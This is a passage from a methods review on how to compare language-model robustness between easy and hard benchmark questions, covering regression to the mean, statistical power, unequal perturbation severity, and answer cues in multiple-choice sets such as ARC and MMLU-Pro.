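The pattern can look strong. In one study, Cacioli sorted questions by Llama 3's accuracy and checked how the updated Llama 3.1 did on them. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 had solved at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by more than measurement error could explain and none got worse. Of the 187 it had solved at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

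Cacioli attributes this partly to regression to the mean and partly to real differences between the versions. Luck on individual runs can't explain much of it, because the averages over ten runs were very stable. But Cacioli left out questions that both versions always failed or always solved. A question that Llama 3 never solved therefore stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 solved it at least once, which guarantees some improvement in the low group.

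He et al. grouped mathematics questions by a model's accuracy, then trained the model to write shorter answers. After training, accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly on the hardest questions and fell slightly on the easiest, while many questions in between improved. They suggest that long answers had led the model away from correct solutions. Some of this pattern would appear without any training if the runs used to sort the questions also supplied the "before" score. A second set of runs on the untrained model would show how much.

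Other studies keep only the questions that the model solved at first:

- *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) measures "retention", the share of initially solved questions that a model keeps solving through up to eight presentations. Retention can stay level or fall, but never rise.
- *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) looked for failures among rewrites of 220 questions that the model had answered correctly, and set aside 30 that it had not.
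- The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* also labels only problems that the model solved.

This filter is useful for studying how alterations turn right answers into wrong ones, but it makes hard questions look more fragile than they are. For example, an easy tier might have 90% accuracy and a hard tier 30%, both with ρ = 0.78. If researchers keep only the questions solved on one run and retest them unaltered, accuracy will fall by 2 points on the easy tier and 15 on the hard one, because a larger share of the right answers on hard questions were lucky. Requiring several right answers in a row, as Ishraq and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

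*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives another reason not to select questions by a model's own mistakes. Each model would get a different set of questions, and larger models would get harder ones because they make fewer mistakes. The study instead used a fixed rule to generate the same failed actions for every model.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with unbiased tiers, a small hard tier can seem to gain or lose accuracy by chance. The standard-error formula used for the ARC science questions also gives the number of questions needed for a reliable comparison. If a share *f* of a tier's *n* questions flips, with losses and repairs nearly balanced, the accuracy drop, written as a proportion, has a variance of about *f*/*n*, and the difference between two such drops has a variance of about 2*f*/*n*.

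Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The difference Δ must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

*n* = 2.80² × 2*f* / Δ²

For a difference of 4 percentage points and a flip rate of 15%, this gives 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.0016, or about 1,470 questions per tier. With a flip rate of 5% it would be about 490, and with 30% about 2,940.

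The formula can also be turned around to give the smallest difference that a test is likely to detect. For two tiers of equal size and a flip rate of 15%:

| Questions per tier | Detectable difference between the two drops |
|---|---|
| 17 (the hard tier in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*) | 37 points |
| 30 (one year of AIME problems) | 28 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 300 (about the size of the ARC sets in Navarro Carranza's test) | 9 |
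| 1,470 | 4 |

Adding easy questions helps only a little. Even with an unlimited number of them, detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 740 hard questions, and with 30 hard questions the smallest detectable difference would still be 20 points. At a flip rate of 15%, 30 questions produce only four or five flips, but an exact test can reach the usual significance threshold only with at least six flips, all in the same direction.

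Running each question many times, as He and colleagues did with 32 runs per AIME problem, removes some of this uncertainty. If all the flips came from luck on individual runs, 32 runs of each version would lower the smallest detectable difference between two tiers of 30 problems from 28 points to 5. If half the variance instead came from alterations that really help some problems and harm others, the smallest detectable difference would be about 20 points, because another 30 problems could react quite differently. More runs therefore make the result precise for these 30 problems, but testing whether it holds for hard problems in general requires more problems.

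*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* accounts for such limits by setting a minimum of 20 failed questions for interpreting the results on a type of alteration. In one test on new questions, every type had far fewer than 20 failed questions.

### The most striking result out of many

A surprising result is much less surprising when it is the best of many. In the study by Roh and colleagues, accuracy on the hard tier could have risen in any of 45 combinations of model and rewrite. Suppose the rewrites made no real difference, and each of the 17 exercises had a 7.5% chance of changing from wrong to right and the same chance of changing from right to wrong. A net gain of four or more exercises would then have a 1.4% chance of occurring in any one combination, but a 48% chance of occurring in at least one of 45 independent combinations.

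The real combinations reuse the same exercises and models, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, chance could produce a gain of about four exercises, the largest in the study, somewhere in a table of this size.

A common correction is Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) applied it to 44 comparisons. With 45 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0011 to be significant, which requires at least 11 flips in the same direction. In a tier of 17 exercises, the rewrite would have to change nearly two thirds of the answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

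Another approach is to simulate how many changes the analysis would find by chance. Cacioli randomly swapped the labels of the old and new model versions 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes. Llama had more improvements and more deteriorations than the swaps usually produced. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were within the range expected by chance, which extended to 299.

The most striking result also tends to shrink when someone repeats the test, because luck probably inflated it the first time. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two gaps between versions of a model, each based on a single run of the older version. Only one gap held up when the test was repeated under a plan fixed beforehand.

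### Using an unaltered retest

Retesting a model on the same question shows how much its score changes without any alteration. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a retest to test whether a hint helps language models find a word from its definition. They selected words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts, then gave it 20 more attempts with the same prompt. The models found 11.2% of the English words and 4.5% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean.

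Giving the correct first letter raised the English figure to 61.6%, a gain of about 50 points over the retest, rather than the 62 points measured from the original score of zero. With a wrong first letter, the models found 4.8% of the words. That was lower than on the retest, so the wrong letter did harm, though it would seem to have helped if compared with the original zero.

Retesting can also show that a model's individual answers change even when its total score barely does. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on one run and 8 on the next. It gave the same verdict on only 11 of them, so seven verdicts changed even though the problems were unaltered.

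The retest prompt must not reveal how the first attempt went. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told models that their previous answer was wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by only 2.45% on average. When a question has two options, this reveals the correct answer, so the result doesn't measure regression to the mean.

Retesting a model on the same wording can miss errors caused by that wording. A model set to avoid randomness will usually repeat its answer, which makes ρ look like 1. But it may have failed the question only because the original wording happened to suit it badly, in which case almost any rewording could correct the answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that different alterations acted largely like different sources of noise, which makes this explanation more plausible. Sorting questions by the model's answers to a separate rewording avoids the problem, as long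 as the comparison excludes both that rewording and those answers.

A sound comparison of easy and hard questions would therefore work like this:

1. Set the tiers, the main comparison and the number of questions before looking at the results.
2. Sort the questions by human labels, other models, or separate runs of the tested model on a separate wording.
3. Run the original and altered versions several times each. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), for example, used 30 runs of each version.
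4. Split the original runs into two halves and compare them in each tier, as an unaltered retest.
5. Subtract the altered score from the original score within each tier, and compare the two drops.

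## Whether hard and easy questions receive equally severe changes

A comparison between easy and hard questions is unfair if the alterations increase the difficulty of one tier more than the other, even if the tiers are unbiased and have plenty of questions. This can happen even when researchers apply the same rule, such as "change the numbers", to every question.

### One rule, different amounts of change

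Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new numbers, either from 1 to 99 or from 1 to 9,999. The wording and the method of solution stayed the same. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate of their six models:

| Numbers in the problem | Accuracy | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
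|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 to 99 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 52.1% | 39.9% | 8.0% |

Most of the extra errors were slips in arithmetic, although reasoning errors also became five times as common.

The effect of larger numbers depends on the question. One of the problems asks for the total price of 5 kg of apples at $2 per kilogram and 3 packs of sugar that each cost $1 less than a kilogram of apples, which comes to $13. With 4,817 kg at $3,926 per kilogram, the apples alone cost $18,911,542. A problem that only adds two numbers would take much less work, even with four-digit values. Since hard problems often have more steps, changing the numbers may affect them more.

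Rewording can make a dense contest problem easier to understand by splitting it into readable sentences, but it has little to clarify in a short question about apples.

Some questions don't allow a given edit. For example, a problem that asks for every whole number with some property may contain no numbers to replace. Other questions restrict the edit. In one triangle problem from the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, new side lengths are valid only if the second-longest side is more than twice the shortest.

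Some studies reuse the original question when an edit fails, as Srivastava and colleagues did for problems they could not vary. A difficulty tier with many such questions will therefore look robust.

### How the AIMO challenge labels answers

The clearest example of unequal treatment comes from Ishraq and colleagues, who entered the AIMO challenge. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model's answer is "robust" or "spurious", meaning that the model fails when the problem changes.

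The organisers use seven types of edit. Five are rewording, renaming, moving the mathematics into another setting ("domain"), and adding distracting details or typing errors. The other two draw on expert knowledge. One keeps the answer but exploits mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions, and the other makes the problem unsolvable.

The published descriptions of the labels differ. In the organisers' proposal, an answer is spurious if the model fails most of the altered versions. According to the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, a robust model passes every check, while a spurious one relies on at least one misleading pattern. Ishraq and colleagues checked the published labels and found that the most damaging type of edit determines each label.

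Under that rule, each extra type of edit gives the model another chance to fail. If every type had an independent 15% chance of causing a large enough drop, 39% of the answers would be labeled spurious with three types and 68% with seven. Labels on two problems are comparable only if both went through the same types of edit.

### A relation that reverses between problem sets

Ishraq and colleagues tried to predict the robustness labels from their measure of difficulty, the expected length of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning. They trained the predictor on 497 olympiad problems without robustness labels, and classified problems with short expected reasoning as robust.

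The predictor was right on 28 of the 34 labelled cases from small models. Always giving the same answer for each model got 18 right, and using problem length got 24. On the challenge's hidden cases, the predictor beat fixed answers by only one case out of 14 in one track and two out of 21 in the other.

Easier problems were more robust in the competition set, with a score of 0.88 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.00), but less robust in MATH, with a score of 0.35 (0.25 to 0.45). A score of 0.5 would mean no relation between difficulty and robustness.

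The competition result of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears. Ishraq and colleagues chose to treat easy problems as robust after examining the same labelled cases. The models' actual reasoning lengths gave a score of 0.71, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.94, which is compatible with no relation. Whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels also agreed, so the 34 cases provide less evidence than 34 separate problems would.

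The reversal on MATH may come from domain rewrites, which determined most of the labels there. The data include domain rewrites for 88% of the easiest problems (level 1) but only 45% of the hardest (level 5). When DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had solved the original problem, a domain rewrite lowered its accuracy by at least 25 points in 86% of cases.

If this rate were the same at every level, domain rewrites would make about 76% of level-1 problems fragile (0.88 × 0.86) but only 39% of level-5 problems (0.45 × 0.86). Harder problems would look far more robust even though the rewrites were equally harmful at both levels.

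On the 39 MATH problems that had no domain rewrite, easier problems were again more robust. This fits the idea that unequal rewriting explains the reversal, but the subset is small, and Ishraq and colleagues chose it after seeing the reversal. They call the explanation plausible and don't treat the subset as proof that their predictor works on MATH.

Their attempt to produce more labels shows one way such gaps could arise. They had a language model write new versions of problems and kept a version only if three other models still reached the original answer. This check passed 88% of the rewordings but only 74% of the domain rewrites. Some versions failed only because one of the checking models had no clear majority answer.

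This kind of check can remove the most severe edits along with the faulty ones. Checking models are more likely to fail on hard problems, so hard problems would lose more of their severe versions and look more robust. The new labels also agreed poorly with the official ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 on 24 cases (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Which problems count as robust may therefore depend on who writes the new versions.

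### Contradictions and familiar problems

On the competition problems, added premises that contradict the rest of the problem mattered much more than domain rewrites. These contradictions were the deciding edit in 43% of cases across eight AI systems, although this figure is based on only seven problems. The competition labels therefore largely reflect whether a model detects that a problem has become impossible, while the MATH labels mostly reflect whether it can handle a new setting.

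The small models were bad at noticing contradictions. Ishraq and colleagues gave two of them 164 contest problems containing contradictions that people had verified. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and it gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B usually ran out of tokens before finishing.

Difficulty also correlates with familiarity, which Ishraq and colleagues measured by how well a model could predict a problem's text. Harder olympiad problems were more familiar to all four small models, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.50, perhaps because famous contest problems appear often in training data.

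A model might be more likely to miss a change to a familiar problem. On 177 problems that Qwen3.5-4B had solved twice, it detected an added contradiction 23% of the time in the most familiar fifth and 39% of the time in the least familiar fifth. Hard competition problems could therefore look fragile because they are familiar and the model doesn't check the new premise. The evidence is weak, because the rank correlation was only 0.26, and among problems of similar length it fell to 0.14, with an interval that included zero.

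### Small edits with very different effects

*MATH-Perturb* shows how much the type of edit matters when the original questions stay the same. Twelve doctoral students made small changes to level-5 MATH problems, producing for 279 of them both a simple version, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it doesn't.

One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and some of its wrong answers were the original answer, 1/12.

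The losses below follow from the accuracies that *MATH-Perturb* reports:

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, simple version | Drop, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | −0.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 6.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 5.0 | 26.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | −2.5 | 11.8 |
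| Average of all 18 models | 54.0% | 2.5 | 19.9 |

(The abstract of *MATH-Perturb* gives a loss of 16.49 points for o1-mini because it compares the hard versions with the simple ones instead of the originals.)

The same questions lost eight times as much accuracy under hard perturbations as under simple ones, so even a few hard perturbations could distort a comparison of tiers. If a fifth of the perturbations in one tier were accidentally hard, its average loss would rise from 2.5 to about 6 points. That increase is almost as large as the gap between Mistral's losses on easy and hard science questions in Navarro Carranza's study.

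An automatic similarity check wouldn't prevent this. When the researchers used each new version to search for its original by meaning, they nearly always found it, whether the version was hard or simple.

*MATH-Perturb* can't show whether easy problems would lose more or less accuracy than hard ones, because all 279 of its problems are from level 5. The newest models it tests date from early 2025, so its results also don't show how current models handle hard perturbations.

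Some newer models have failed after milder edits. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* proposal, GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on an olympiad problem after it was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typing errors were added. The organisers selected these examples to show that their edits could cause failures, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Added clauses in GSM-Symbolic

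An influential early test raised the difficulty of school problems one clause at a time. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a problem about a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Price of the call | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.60 a minute, then $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause added | The price also falls to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | $18 |

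Accuracy fell with each added clause, generally by more each time. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning formally, since the number of steps rises only at a steady rate.

Accuracy losses can grow with each added clause even if every clause adds the same difficulty. Suppose each clause lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1, starting from log-odds of 3, or about 95% accuracy. Three clauses lower accuracy to 88%, 73% and then 50%, with losses of 7, 15 and 23 points. The losses grow because the same drop in log-odds lowers accuracy more near 50% than near 100%.

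If the chance of error per step were constant, the losses would shrink slightly, so the results count against that assumption. But a clause does not always correspond to one step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. The discount in the phone problem, for example, requires both a comparison and a percentage.

Milder changes had smaller effects. Accuracy stayed much closer to the original when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Irrelevant details could greatly reduce accuracy if they seemed to call for a calculation. In a problem about picking kiwis, o1-mini subtracted five kiwis because the text said they were "a bit smaller than average". So a rule such as "add an irrelevant sentence" can produce edits of very different severity.

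Newer models lose little accuracy when only names and numbers change. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *GSM-SEM* that accuracy on GSM-Symbolic was 2.2 points lower than on the original questions for o3 and for GPT-5.1 with minimal reasoning, and 0.9 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models lost 4 to 6 points on GSM-Plus, which also adds distractors and changes the calculations. The GSM-Symbolic figures don't cover the versions with added clauses.

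Singh and colleagues also wrote their own variants, which keep the calculation but change the story, for example from a spreading plague to a spreading rumour. They gave each variant to three other models and, at the strictest setting, discarded it if all three agreed. The average relative drop in accuracy at that setting was about 28%, much larger than with looser filters.

Such a filter could make easy questions lose more accuracy than hard ones by giving them more severe changes. All three models solve most ordinary rewrites of an easy question, so the filter keeps mainly the unusually severe ones. The models often disagree on hard questions anyway, so it keeps ordinary rewrites of those too.

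### Measuring how much an edit changes the difficulty

To correct for unequal edits, researchers need to measure how much each edit changes a question's difficulty, which can vary widely. In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency Through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied 44 types of edit to five GSM8K problems and five programming tasks. Some edits change only the form of the question, while others change what the solver has to work out.

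In one example, a merchant can buy either $5,000 of jewellery, which will gain 2.5%, or $8,000 of gadgets, which will gain 1.2%. The jewellery gives the larger profit, $125. Replacing the 2.5% with *x*% turns this short calculation into a problem with two cases, where the larger profit is 50*x* dollars if *x* is above 1.92 and $96 otherwise.

Measuring how long people take to solve each version of a question would give a common scale for the severity of different edits. This measure would not depend on the models being tested, but the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models.

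*LPDS* instead estimates difficulty from the model's answers. It compares the model's reasoning on a new version of a problem with its reasoning on versions it solved, and treats a larger difference as a sign of greater difficulty. It then searches for names and numbers that increase this difference. The versions it found reduced accuracy by up to five times as much as randomly chosen versions did, even though the problem's logic stayed the same. The tests used Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models, all from 2024.

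This shows that a single template can produce both mild and severe versions, so a comparison that takes only one or two versions of each question depends heavily on chance. The measure is less suitable for comparing tiers because it depends on the output of the model under test, so it partly measures the failure it is supposed to explain. *LPDS* also uses about 200 solved versions of a problem for reference, which may be hard to collect for problems the model rarely solves.

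Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of models and had another model suggest what made some questions hard. One suggestion for GSM8K was having to keep track of at least four different things. They then edited questions to add or remove the suggested feature. For example, they added shirts to a shopping list with three kinds of clothing and removed one of four dogs from a problem about walking distances.

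| Question set | Purpose of the edit | Accuracy before → after | Edits that worked as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Make harder | 45.0% → 29.8% | 100 of 141 |
| GSM8K | Make easier | 25.6% → 57.8% | 47 of 51 |
| BBH (logic puzzles) | Make harder | 60.6% → 36.8% | 52 of 67 |
| BBH (logic puzzles) | Make easier | 36.8% → 65.3% | 47 of 55 |

An edit can therefore raise accuracy a lot without any change in the model's reasoning ability. The GSM8K questions that Cui and colleagues were able to make easier were originally harder than the ones they made more difficult, with accuracy of 25.6% against 45.0% before editing. This makes sense, because an editor can remove a complication only from a question that has one. A careless rewriter might also remove complications by accident, and would have more opportunities to do so on hard questions.

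These results come from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the edits were intended to change the questions' difficulty. They show that simplification can produce large gains on hard questions, but they don't measure how often ordinary paraphrasing simplifies a question.

### When an edit repairs a faulty question

Some questions are hard only because something is wrong with them. Cui and colleagues found that GSM8K questions with a faulty reference answer were 3.7 log-odds harder than the others. A model with a 90% chance of being marked correct on an ordinary question would have only an 18% chance on one of these. The estimate depends on few cases, because a language model identified only about 1% of the test questions as having faulty answers.

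Whether an edit repairs a faulty question depends on what is wrong with it. If a paraphrase keeps a wrong reference answer, the model scores badly on both versions and the question seems stable. If the researchers instead change the numbers and calculate the new answer correctly, the fault disappears and accuracy can jump.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions per tier. The model never gets credit for a faulty question, and the alteration lowers its accuracy on sound questions by 4 points:

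| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty originals | 1 | 10 |
| Accuracy on sound originals | 90% | 50% |
| Overall original accuracy | 89.1% | 45% |
| Accuracy after alteration and repair | 86% | 46% |
| Accuracy drop | 3.1 | −1 |

Accuracy on the hard tier rises by one point even though the alteration made every sound question harder. Faulty questions will be most concentrated in the hard tier if researchers sort questions by how often models fail them, because nearly every good model is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

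Ambiguous wording can disappear in a similar way. A rewriter may settle on one meaning without noticing the other. This choice is more likely to help if the rewriter knows the answer, as in one of the two methods that Singh and colleagues used to generate variants. The story versions in Roh and colleagues' programming test might also have clarified some hard exercises, which would explain a gain in accuracy without deeper reasoning. Checking this would require comparing the original and story versions of each exercise whose answer changed from wrong to right.

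Quality checks can add to the bias if only failures trigger them. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues re-examined a question by hand if fewer than two models solved it. This check catches broken versions, but not ones that have accidentally become too easy.

### Making the edits comparable

A fair test would apply the same types of edit to every question, with the same number of versions for each type. If a question doesn't allow one type of edit, researchers should leave it out of the results for that type instead of reusing the original question. They should also report how many questions they leave out from each difficulty tier, since the remaining ones may not be typical of that tier.

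The edits also need to be equally strong at each difficulty level. When numbers are changed, the size of the intermediate results needs to be controlled as well as the size of the numbers in the question. Added details need to include the same number of equally tempting distractors at each level.

People who know the subject should then check both versions of every question without knowing which is the original. They should solve each version, look for faults and ambiguities, and judge whether the two need the same method and about the same number of steps. Singh and colleagues had two people review every variant, but reviewers who see only the variants can't tell whether an edit repaired a faulty original.

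Finally, a study should report results separately for each combination of difficulty tier and type of edit. An average across types can mislead even when each type is equally harmful in both tiers. Suppose that rewording lowers accuracy by 2 points and domain rewrites lower it by 20, in both tiers. If 88% of the edits to easy questions and 45% of those to hard questions are domain rewrites, the average losses are 17.8 and 10.1 points. The hard questions seem much more robust, but the difference disappears when the two types of edit are reported separately.

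## Whether hard questions depend less on surface cues and memorised answers

Even when edits are equally strong, easy questions may lose more accuracy than hard ones because models were answering them from surface cues. A surface cue is a feature that helps predict the answer without solving the task, such as a familiar phrase or an option that looks different from the rest. Rewording can break the cue. If hard questions lack such cues, a model that gets them right must have solved them, and its method should still work after rewording.

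### What the claim predicts

In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Cues are enough to answer many easy questions but few hard ones. A cue-only model, which sees just the options or a few keywords, should therefore score well above chance on the easy tier and close to chance on the hard one.
2. The full model, which sees the whole question, owes part of its easy-tier accuracy to these cues.
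3. The alteration breaks cues equally often in both tiers.
4. Accuracy then falls mainly on the easy questions, and especially on those that the cue-only model could answer.

The size of the loss depends on three quantities. Let *c* be the share of a tier's questions that the model gets right by using a cue, *q* the share of those cues that the alteration breaks, and *r* the model's chance of being right without the cue. Then

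accuracy drop = 100 × *c* × *q* × (1 − *r*)

In this invented example, the alteration breaks half of the cues:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from a cue | 40% | 5% |
| Drop if the model can only guess without the cue (four options) | 15 points | 1.9 points |
| Drop if it could solve 90% of those easy questions anyway | 2 points | 1.9 points |

The last row shows the weak point of the argument. For the argument to hold, cues must be both common in easy questions and necessary for answering them, but a capable model can often solve an easy question without the cues.

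The formula only predicts losses, but altering a question can also help the model if it breaks a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model scores below chance on the hard tier when given only the cues, we would therefore expect altering hard questions to raise its accuracy.

### Question sets that filter out cues

ARC-Challenge is a hard set of exactly this kind. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used two simple programs to split ARC's 7,787 questions. The first searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an option. The second measured how often words from the question and the option, *x* and *y*, occur near each other:

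PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))]

Pointwise mutual information is high when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. "Barometer" and "pressure" do, so both programs could answer what a barometer measures. That question went into ARC-Easy. Another question was which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears unusually often with "hardness", a wrong option. Both programs failed, so the question went into ARC-Challenge.

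| Program | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, original collection | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| Word co-occurrence | 2.0% | 77.8% |
| Text search, different collection | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The first two programs score near zero on ARC-Challenge, far below chance, because the set was built from questions they got wrong. When Clark and colleagues gave the search program a different collection of text, its score rose by 19 points on the hard questions and fell by 12 on the easy ones. The questions were the same and the program can't reason. Both scores moved towards its average because it had lost the particular text matches that had sorted the questions into hard and easy. The same thing happens when researchers sort questions by a model's own failures.

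Paraphrasing could have a similar effect on a language model that partly relies on word associations. That would fit Mistral's smaller loss on ARC-Challenge in Navarro Carranza's test. Researchers could check this by running the co-occurrence program on the paraphrased questions too and seeing whether Mistral's answers changed on the same questions as the program's.

The material in ARC-Challenge is no more advanced than the material in ARC-Easy. Eighth-grade questions make up 41% of both sets, and the other grades are similarly balanced. ARC-Challenge shows the effect of removing questions that simple cues can answer, but questions that are hard for other reasons may still contain many cues.

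Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a less direct filter to build *MMLU-Pro*. They gave the exam questions in MMLU to eight small models and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. Some of these were probably answerable from cues, but the filter also removes questions about facts that most models have learned.

### Less variation on MMLU-Pro

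Wang and colleagues then tested models with 24 prompt styles. Scores generally varied by 4 to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on MMLU-Pro, with maximums of 10.98% and 3.74%. The harder benchmark was clearly more stable, but much else had changed too:

- Most questions have ten options instead of four, with GPT-4-Turbo writing the additional ones. This lowers the chance level from 25% to about 10%.
- Many questions are new and come from science and mathematics collections.
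- Experts removed questions with wrong answers or missing information.
- GPT-4o's accuracy is 72.6% instead of 88.7%.
- A chain of thought raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.1 points, compared with 1.5 on MMLU.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain why MMLU-Pro scores are more stable than MMLU scores when the prompt style changes. At GPT-4o's accuracy on the two benchmarks, the p(1 − p) rule implies that the same shift in log-odds would move accuracy about twice as much on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, although a wide mix of easy and hard questions would weaken that prediction. The larger role of reasoning in MMLU-Pro is a plausible explanation. Cues in the answer options are a poor explanation, because changing the prompt style doesn't change the options.

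Later tests also suggest that MMLU-Pro has no shortage of such cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They tested it on questions it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Options-only accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
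|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The last column is accuracy above chance divided by the maximum possible accuracy above chance. The two harder benchmarks have stronger cues, whereas the first step of the argument implies they should have weaker ones. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to wrong options written by language models, which a trained model can learn to recognise.

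A model doesn't always use a cue that is present. Before the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 ordinary models with and without the question. Removing the question lowered accuracy a lot on ARC and MMLU. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same either way without reasoning, but reasoning clearly widened the gap. The right answers they gave to these hard questions without reasoning may therefore have come largely from the options, though equal scores don't prove that they got the same questions right.

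An options-only score also exaggerates the problem, because a model can sometimes work out the question from the options. If the options are four planets and only one has rings, you can guess that the question asks which planet has rings. When models tried this on ARC and chose the right option, they had guessed the original question in 83% of cases.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options without guessing what it asks. By this stricter measure, 12% of the questions in each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro have shortcuts. In SuperGPQA, models scored higher on questions with shortcuts than on those without (53% against 47%), but in MMLU they scored lower (76% against 80%). Other differences between the questions could explain either gap, but neither result suggests that cues matter only on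 easy benchmarks.

### When a changed word is more than a cue

A large loss after rewording doesn't prove that a model relied on cues. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a language model replaced words in MMLU questions and options with synonyms. This lowered average accuracy across 23 models by 7.7 points, whereas rearranging the sentences lowered it by only 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface wording than on abstract knowledge of language.

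One of their examples suggests another cause. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The altered version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes "Expectancy-value", another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might well find the altered version harder, because the names of the theories are part of what the question tests.

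The pattern across models also suggests that the synonyms damaged some questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell 8.1 points from 62.8%, and the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B's fell 9.7 points from 86.1%. A constant shift in log-odds that lowered Llama's accuracy by 8.1 points would have lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by only about 4.5. It looks more as though the synonyms spoiled a certain share of the questions for every model. If hard questions contain more technical terms, synonyms will spoil more of them, and hard questions will look more dependent on cues than they are.

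### Why uncertain models may use cues more

There is also a good argument that cues matter more on hard questions, because a weak cue can decide the answer when the model has little other evidence. A misleading cue that lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1 reduces its probability from 98% to 95% if the model is confident, but from 50% to 27% if it is undecided.

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, using 12 versions of the prompt for each question. The models were most confident, as measured by the probability they gave their chosen option, on questions where the wording made little difference. This partly follows from how confidence is measured, because rewording a prompt can more easily change a model's answer when its top option has only a narrow lead.

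Zhuo and colleagues also rewrote open-ended requests and had another model grade the answers. Answer quality changed by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, and by 0.01 to 0.04 on the easier AlpacaEval. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the two sets use different grading scales and comparison answers. But on Arena Hard, rewriting a request changed answer quality almost as much as switching between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, while on AlpacaEval it changed quality far less than switching did.

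Difficulty didn't make every model unstable, though. On programming exercises, Llama-3-70B tended to fail the ones it found hard under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved its hard ones under some prompts and failed them under others. Both kinds of question count as hard, but a cue has little room to change the result when the model fails under every prompt.

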